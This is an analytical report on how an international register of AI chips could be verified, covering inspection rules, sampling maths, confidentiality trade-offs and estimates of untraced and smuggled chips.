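Suppose a warehouse lists 10,000 chips and 1,000 are missing. An inspector picks 20 identifiers, and two of the chips aren't there. The manager says that both left by truck this morning and that the paperwork is coming. If chips may come and go at any time, the manager can give this answer for every missing chip.

Baker's solution is to make data centres and storage sites keep each chip for a minimum period before sending it on. Baker doesn't say how long, but if the period were 30 days, an inspector who came on 15 June could choose to check any chip that had arrived since the middle of May, and the manager could not claim that it had already left legally. Baker compares this with the IAEA's "mailbox" declarations.

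A long holding period would be expensive. With a 30-day period, a distributor that handled 1,000 chips a day would always have at least 30,000 in stock, worth about $1 billion at the average price Megaspeed paid. A three-day period would still keep 3,000 chips in the building, which is plenty for a random check. But the manager would know which chips the inspectors could test this way, and could keep those accounted for while older stock disappeared.

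### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose much tighter control in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI argues that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. The draft agreement would ban large AI training runs everywhere, with the United States and China in charge of enforcement. The chip register is meant to make it possible to check compliance with the ban.

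Its main rules for chips are:

- Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility.
- Countries have 120 days to find these groups, move them if necessary and register them. They must update the register at least every 90 days.
- Nobody may move AI chips without 14 days' notice and the approval of the agreement's technical body, except in an emergency.
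- Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction.
- Factories must stop making AI chips if inspectors can't track their output.

The 14 days' notice would close the gap in Baker's holding period. If a chip is missing and nobody announced its departure 14 days earlier, the owner has broken the rules, no matter how long the chip had been there.

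A large data centre could stay where it is, under private ownership. The owner of a smaller group of chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them over the internet. Inspectors would need to be able to reach every site from an international airport within about 12 hours.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two ordinary eight-chip servers would be exempt, but three in the same building would not. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to complete the smallest training run that the draft requires inspectors to monitor, and about two years to complete the smallest one that it bans.

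Chips in smaller groups would not be on the register. For example, 100,000 H100s could sit in 6,250 groups of 16. Splitting them up to avoid registration would violate the draft, but inspectors would have to find many of the groups to show that this had happened. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. The threshold is therefore well below the size they expect inspectors to find easily. National authorities would have to find the smaller sites through compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with data-centre technicians. These methods would work against a company hiding chips from its government, but not against a government hiding its own.

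The draft also requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't check, and inspectors or approved equipment must keep confirming that the chips are off. Unlike a timing check, this rule keeps chips monitored even when they don't respond. It also protects secrets, because inspectors can confirm that a rack has no power without seeing any code or data. The drawback is that owners can't use the chips, which governments would probably resist most at military sites.

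### Checking use and opening racks

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because only a few companies make the chips and several small data centres may be able to train one model together. A register can begin with simple methods such as counting chips in data centres, which inspectors could start almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* of their work.

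A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is doing, so Baker and colleagues would add *compute accounting*. The owner would list the work its chips have done, and inspectors would check that the total is plausible, for example with power meters. Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips at a site, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner declares 5 million hours of work and 2 million hours of idleness, 200,000 hours are unexplained. An owner could also hide a training run by falsely declaring chips idle, even if every chip was in its registered location, so the register has to record idle time as well as location.

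Baker and colleagues also set a less demanding goal than the draft agreement. They want to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a few hundred missing chips would matter much less. They think technicians could fit some monitoring devices to existing chips, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers improve them.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest enclosing and monitoring groups of dozens to hundreds of chips, which they call pods. Replacing a dead chip means opening the pod, which interrupts continuity of knowledge just as servicing a sealed warhead does. They say the owner could leave the dead chip in place and prove that it is off, or an inspector could be present for the repair.

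How often this would happen depends on the failure rate, and few figures are public. At the 0.45% annual rate in the group that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a 72-chip rack would need about one replacement every three years, but a site with 100,000 chips would need more than one a day. It might make sense to station inspectors permanently at a site that large, as the United States did at Votkinsk.

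For military users, Harack and colleagues suggest putting chips in a shipping container. Both sides would inspect it at a joint facility, and the owner would then take it to a secret location. Sensors would keep reporting that nobody had opened it, and if contact failed, the owner might have to bring it back for another inspection. The register would then show what was in the container but not where it was. Chips that broke could not be repaired until the container returned, so the owner would need to include spares. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. They worry, among other things, that a rival could set off a minor earthquake and work out the container's location from when its sensors registered the shaking.

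### One chip from delivery to destruction

New START sorted missiles into a full set of statuses, but neither Baker nor Scher and colleagues do this for chips. The table gives a proposed set of statuses for a single chip, number 60218. The last column separates rules that researchers have proposed from inferences. The time limits of five and 30 days come from New START.

| Stage | Status | Where the chip may be | Notification | Basis |
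|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the factory | In transit | On the way to a declared site, for up to 30 days | 14 days before departure and again on arrival | Limited transit: Baker. Advance notice: Scher and colleagues. The 30 days and arrival notice: inference |
| Waits in its box | Spare | Declared storage site or data centre | Within five days, naming the building | Permitted sites: Baker. Status and notice: inference |
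| Goes into a rack | Installed | Declared data centre | Within five days, naming the rack | Permitted site: Baker. Status and notice: inference |
| Has no electricity | Idle | Same rack, with inspectors or equipment confirming that it is off | At the start and end, with an expected restart date | Verified power-off: Scher and colleagues. Use for power shortages: inference |
| Stops working | Failed | Same rack, or a sealed room at the site | Within five days | Counts as working: Scher and colleagues. Location and notice: inference |
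| Goes for repair | In repair | Listed repair site | 14 days before departure and again on arrival | Inspector at removal: Harack and colleagues. Advance notice: Scher and colleagues. Repair site: inference |
| Another chip takes its slot | Old chip "in repair", new chip "installed" | Each follows its own rule | One notice with both identifiers | Inference |
| Workers destroy it | Eliminated | Elimination site | Destruction certificate | Supervision: Baker. Certificate: Scher and colleagues |

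The "spare" category could be large. With a register, Megaspeed would have had to list every chip outside its data centres as spare and name the warehouse where it was stored before anyone asked, which would have given inspectors a specific claim to try to disprove.

Suppose chip 60218 goes into a data centre with 50,000 chips but only 40 megawatts of power. Each chip uses more than a kilowatt at full speed, so at least 10,000 must be off or running slowly. Electricity records would support the owner's claim that there isn't enough power for all the chips, but they couldn't show that 60218 was one of the idle ones, because the owner might be running the chips in turns. Disconnecting whole racks and sealing the switches would be simpler.

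A treaty limiting AI chips would also have to cover idle ones, as with empty missile silos under New START. It would need one limit for chips in use and a higher one for all chips, so that no country could keep a large idle reserve for a crisis.

When chip 60218 fails, it stays in the total. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, a world stock of 20.2 million chips would produce about 91,000 failures a year, or 250 a day. If owners could remove failed chips from the register without showing them to anyone, they could hide a large theft by reporting the stolen chips as failures. A country with 2 million chips should expect around 9,000 failures a year, so a report of 50,000 would be suspicious. The comparison is rough, because the rate comes from only about five replacements a year in one small group, and a bad batch or a hot building could make it several times higher.

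The notice rule would delay repairs. If 250 chips fail every day and each waits 14 days for permission to leave, about 3,500 will be waiting at any time. The technical body would probably have to approve regular shipments in advance and let owners fill in the identifiers later. Baker's list of permitted places doesn't include repair shops, so the treaty would need to add them unless a factory does the work.

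The manufacturer may send a replacement, number 71544, before anyone has examined chip 60218. If a clerk types the new number over the old one, 60218 disappears from the records while it is still on a shelf and perhaps easy to fix. The old chip needs its own entry until workers destroy it. A technician may also replace a whole board because one chip on it has failed, and the notice then has to list the working chips on that board too.

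If 60218 is beyond repair, it goes to an elimination site. Inspectors compare its identifier with the register, watch it being destroyed and issue the certificate. The owner's total falls by one only after these steps. Scher and colleagues would also ban the sale of salvaged parts unless the technical body allows it.

### Random checks and unregistered chips

Nobody could inspect 20.2 million chips, but the usual sampling formula gives much smaller numbers. For a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors would need:

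| Missing from a register of 20.2 million | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 464 |
| 10,000 | About 4,650 |
| 1,000 | About 46,500 |
| 17 | About 2.7 million |

The last row shows the smallest group of H100s that Scher and colleagues would put under monitoring. Random checks can't enforce a threshold that low.

The figures assume that inspectors recognise replicas and that each check is independent. But chips tend to go missing by the rack, so checking all 72 chips in one rack is little better than checking one chip at random. Inspectors would do better to check one chip in each of 464 racks.

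The result also goes out of date. If inspectors repeated the exercise every 90 days, when owners update the register, they would need about 1,900 checks a year to look for 100,000 missing chips, or about 19,000 to look for 10,000 missing chips.

Dividing the register by chip status could reduce the number of checks. A missing chip can't send signed reports from its declared data centre, so a cheat has reason to list it as spare or failed. If 1 million registered chips are listed as spares, and these include all 10,000 missing chips, inspectors who check only spares need 230 checks instead of 4,650. A cheat who knew this would list the missing chips under another status, so inspectors would still have to check some chips in every category.

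None of this helps inspectors find chips that never entered the register. If 100,000 chips left a factory unrecorded, or were already in a hidden warehouse when the register began, all 20.2 million entries could still be correct. Inspectors would need factory records, intelligence or a tip to find them.

### What a register would reveal

An accurate register would be valuable to a rival. Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* that data on chip inventories, availability and outages could show how quickly a country can bring its computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are and how reliable its systems are. A rival could combine the register with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, and could store the data until it had better AI to analyse them.

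Daley expects a cycle in which a country that fears spying shares less, which makes the other side less sure that the country is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. The statuses that make a register accurate, such as "idle", "failed" and "in repair", would also reveal the most.

Baker replies that governments have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their civil nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. New START is a closer precedent, because each side reported which missiles were out of their silos and which submarines had unloaded theirs for overhaul. If governments could accept those disclosures about nuclear forces, they may also tolerate a list of broken chips. But those reports went to one other government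 and concerned weapons, whereas a chip register would also contain private companies' business secrets.

Daley's own suggestion is "filterability". Monitoring systems should separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley says nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state, and that some information will always leak.

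With the hash commitments that Glaser and Philippe developed for warheads, a country could reveal only the 464 register entries that inspectors picked at random. It would have to replace every chip's hash on a fixed date, even if the chip hadn't moved, because otherwise a rival could count the changes to work out how many chips had failed or moved.

Even this would leak some information, because a random sample that can detect missing chips also gives good estimates of other facts about the whole stock. If 46 of the 464 chips turned out to be idle, the rival would know that about 10% of all the chips were idle, give or take three percentage points. Inspectors can't easily avoid learning this, since they have to go and look at the chips. Daley's objection therefore holds for national totals and averages, but much less for the condition of any particular data centre. A government's willingness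 to accept that probably depends on how close it thinks the race is.

### Numbers and changing technology

New START covered fewer than a thousand launchers and bombers on each side, while AI chips number in the millions. Sampling largely solves this problem of scale, because the number of checks needed depends on the fraction of chips missing. In an extreme case Baker considered, there were 2.5 billion chips and a violation needed between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting it. Baker estimates that the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year in inventories alone.

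Interrupting the data centres would also cost money. Baker estimated this cost at 0.006% of world income, even assuming that each check would put 100 chips out of use for a day and that AI chips produced all of that income. The equivalent estimate for nuclear inspections was 0.002%. Baker warns that the calculations are very rough, but they suggest that cost alone is not a good reason to reject a register.

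Staffing may be a bigger constraint. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A technician can read a serial number and run a signature test, so the pay gap would affect checks on how owners use their chips more than the count.

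The objection about changing technology is harder to answer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching what 16 H100s can do now would take less than the capacity of a single H100 three years from now. The register would then have to include millions of small owners, or it would no longer cover everything dangerous.

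Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body lower the threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it lower. They would also restrict research into better training methods, so that the threshold wouldn't have to fall so fast. They admit that this restriction is controversial. It would also be much harder to verify than a count of chips.

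A less drastic precaution would be to also register chips that the agreement doesn't limit. If the register recorded every data-centre chip and its specifications from the start, governments could change the threshold later and use the register to identify the chips it covered. They couldn't do this for chips that were exempt from registration when sold, because nobody would know where those had gone.

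More efficient training would also weaken Baker's suggestion that a treaty could require owners to store old chips until they were obsolete, instead of having inspectors watch them being destroyed. A chip that went into storage in 2026 might be able to train a more capable model in 2030 than it could when it was new. Inspectors would have to keep checking the warehouse or watch the chips being destroyed.

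## Estimating how many AI chips are undeclared

Researchers estimate how many chips a register might miss by subtracting the chips whose owners they can identify from the number that manufacturers have sold. No treaty yet requires anyone to declare AI chips, so the remainder is only the chips that outsiders can't trace. Most of these probably belong to ordinary companies.

### Sales minus known owners

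The main figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use them to look for gaps in proposed AI treaties:

| Sold by the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | |

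Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, as its other figures confirm. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the total, or about 14.3 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives about 0.55 million for the AI company xAI and 0.85 million for CoreWeave, which rents out computing. Together, the seven companies have about 15.7 million.

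A register lists individual chips, so its count can't be compared directly with an estimate in H100-equivalents. By April 2025 Chinese companies had probably bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, these amount to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished AI models. One Google TPUv7, by contrast, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

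For Nvidia, Epoch AI works out sales mainly from revenue and typical prices. If a company earned $30 billion from a chip that cost $30,000, it must have sold about a million. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The total includes chips that owners have retired.

A small percentage error in total sales causes a much larger percentage error in the untraced amount. If true sales were 5% lower and the traced amount stayed the same, the untraced 4.5 million would shrink to 3.5 million. Epoch AI once made a mistake of about this size. Its "other" category was around a million too high until April 2026 because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

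Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million untraced. This judgement is plausible. The "other" owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects in countries such as Canada and France, and Tesla, which has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents.

The world total has grown since, and newer evidence suggests it is well above 20.2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million, perhaps because of an earlier cut-off date. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports from Epoch AI's data that the capacity of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Applied to the mid-2025 total of about 12 million, that growth implies roughly 31 million by mid-2026. If 22% were still untraced, that would be nearly 7 million chips.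 Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Why a known owner is not a known location

Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the 2025 total. Epoch AI has no list of the buildings that hold them. Its *AI Chip Owners* covers which companies control the chips but not where the chips are, partly because American companies often build data centres abroad.

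Epoch AI also estimates statistically who owns chips, without tracking individual machines. Nvidia discloses what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers, and financial analysts divide that share among them. Microsoft's part is about 21%, so Epoch AI estimates that it owns roughly that fraction of the chips. Such an estimate would expose a company that declared half its stock, but not one that left out 5%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's own TPUs at between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million spread, for one type of chip at one well-known company, is larger than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

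Many of the chips aren't in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 were running, depending on how long installation takes. The other 4 to 8 million were with server makers, in transit, in storage or waiting for electricity, like the boxed chips at Megaspeed. A legitimate backlog of that size is at least about as large as the total number of chips that remain untraced.

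Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15% of the 20.2 million. But the 15% dates from late 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites and put the world total at roughly 15 million. The identified sites therefore held between 2 and 2.5 million, not the 3 million that 15% of 20.2 million would give.

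Coverage has improved quickly since then. It reached 26% by the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, and 44% across 86 sites in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre research estimates coverage at 46% of running capacity for 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

Researchers usually need a tip before they can find a site. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They matched the buildings they found to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They generally look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and confirm the details with building and air-quality permits. These documents are much harder to get in some countries than in the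 United States. Epoch AI also warns that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

### Counting smuggled chips from known cases

Smuggled chips are part of the untraced remainder because Epoch AI assumes that none came from the largest American customers. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many smuggled chips reached China in 2024 and 2025.

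The first estimate starts from indictments and press reports of diverted or missing chips, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 of these and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together nearly 90% of the total. Neither allegation has been proved in full, and some chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore discounts the figures, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling.

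A simplified version of the calculation shows the effect:

1. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The midpoints are about 106,000 and 55,000. The smaller cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000.
2. It assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, which leaves 153,000.
3. Dividing by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected gives the total.

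| Assumed share detected | Implied total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 50% | 306,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The answer varies eightfold across the rows, even though the evidence is the same in each. Epoch AI's full simulation repeats the calculation with many random values for each input. It gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

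Epoch AI's central estimate of the detection rate is 25%. It based this partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can also reveal earlier shipments. The top of its range is 80% in the main text but 60% in a note, which shows how little the evidence narrows the estimate.

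Using one detection rate for every case may also distort the result, because a $2.5 billion scheme is probably easier to notice than a few dozen chips in a suitcase. If investigators had found every scheme as large as the top two but only one in ten of the smaller ones, the same evidence would imply about 370,000 chips.

### Counting smuggled chips from the Chinese market

Epoch AI's second estimate starts with the people selling banned chips inside China, where the trade is legal. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found a similar number. Some sellers had dozens of chips a month, and one described a single order of 2,000.

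The estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. If 75 sellers each sold 2,000, they would sell 150,000 in total. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so about 183,000 chips would be smuggled a year.

Both inputs are very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million, though both extremes are unlikely to occur together. After adding 2025 and converting to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI gets a median of about 700,000 and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

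Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the first, and gets a median of 660,000 with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, because several brokers appear in both sets of evidence and some of the servers on sale in China may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. This is a little stronger than its model supports, since the model gives about a 5% chance of a total below 290,000.

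Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 2024, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter, extended its figure to 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
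| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

(Medians of lopsided ranges don't add up exactly.) Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100-equivalents but only about 23% higher in physical chips, so much of the disagreement is about which models smugglers carried. Epoch AI thinks about half of the 2025 chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. The overlap between the three ranges is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method.

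Smuggled chips would be about a third of China's computing capacity at the median, and more than half at the top of the range. Such totals can also be checked against how much computing China's AI services need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* calculates a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of the country's stock is working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. That nearly matches ChinaTalk's tally of supply, but assuming 10% would give 5.6 million and 30% would give 1.9 million. This uncertainty is several times larger than the smuggling estimate, so the method can't confirm it.

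### Finding data centres from outside

When sales records fail, inspectors can search for the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, and that detection gets much harder below that. The main reason is cooling:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Why it stands out or doesn't |
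|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units, and the computers fit in a 12-metre container |

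The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study, Joshua Clymer's 2025 work on a data-centre classifier. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Only four sites were below 10 megawatts, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish a threshold. Even a classifier that recognises half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. There were also no misses between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site.

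Some larger sites are difficult too. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data-centre design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

A search of a whole country must also avoid false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000 (a hypothetical rate), a search of a million buildings would produce about 1,000 false leads for inspectors to check.

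Electricity records can also help inspectors find undeclared data centres. A data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, while most offices use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. Researchers estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for a large inspectorate to check. They estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which would be harder to find among millions of other customers with similar loads.

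Newer chips make the size limit less favourable to inspectors. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 8.4 megawatts.

All these figures assume that the owner isn't trying to hide chips. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end hard to conceal. In September 2024, 100,000 would have matched the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI. The same capacity is now about 7% of Colossus 2.

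### How many hidden chips would matter

Two unexplained missiles in Iraq were too few to make much of a force, but the uncertainty about AI chips is large compared with what a serious violation would take. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ a second on paper. If it managed half that speed, which is optimistic, 100,000 of them would finish the run in:

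5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 58 days

A million chips would need about six days, and 10,000 would need about 19 months. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000. That is also slightly more than all the computing SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at 615,000.

The comparison overstates what the smuggled chips could do as a group, because they went to many buyers. A million untraced H100-equivalents scattered among 500 companies would be much less worrying than 100,000 in one building. Developing a leading model also takes more computing than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to other experiments.

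How many hidden chips would be dangerous also depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. On the same assumptions, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the lowest limit in a little over a day, which would be a grave violation, but it would need more than three years to reach the highest, so an agreement with that limit could perhaps tolerate it.

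Better training methods shrink the amount that matters. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the 58-day run changes as follows:

| | H100-equivalents needed | Such runs that a million could do at once |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100,000 | 10 |
| In one year | 33,000 | 30 |
| In two years | 11,000 | 90 |
| In three years | 3,700 | 270 |

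Soon after the second year, the run would fit in a site below the 10,000 mark, where satellite detection becomes unreliable. Even if an inspectorate's uncertainty stayed at a million H100-equivalents, it would cover far more possible violations. Companies with declared chips would have moved ahead by then, so the hidden run would no longer produce a leading model. That would be somewhat reassuring in a race for the best AI, but not under a treaty that bans a fixed level of capability as dangerous.

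### How far supply records and intelligence could narrow the gap

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about counting new chips than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen plants could count new chips as workers made them, and governments could stop production at any plant that refused inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for leading AI chips in the next few years.

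If that worked, the undeclared stock would stop growing when the agreement began. Inspectors would have to search only for chips sold before then, and some of those would wear out each year. Factory records could also replace Epoch AI's revenue estimates for many existing chips. A government that could compel Nvidia and the server makers to hand over serial numbers and delivery addresses would start with far better information than any outside researcher has.

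Intelligence agencies may narrow the gap further. They can recruit informants, intercept messages and buy more satellite time than a nonprofit can. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that public information reveals little about how small a site such agencies could find. Epoch AI raised its coverage from 15% to 46% in about a year, which suggests that much of the missing capacity was unidentified only because nobody had looked for it yet.

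These arguments are convincing for future production and for large sites. They are weaker for chips that have already passed through several resellers, because a manufacturer's records end with the first buyer or two. The Supermicro indictment, for example, describes a buyer that existed largely to pass servers on. At 2.6-fold growth a year, more than 60% of all the AI chips ever sold will have left the factory in the previous 12 months, so each year without factory counts more than doubles the number of chips that inspectors would later have to trace through old paperwork.
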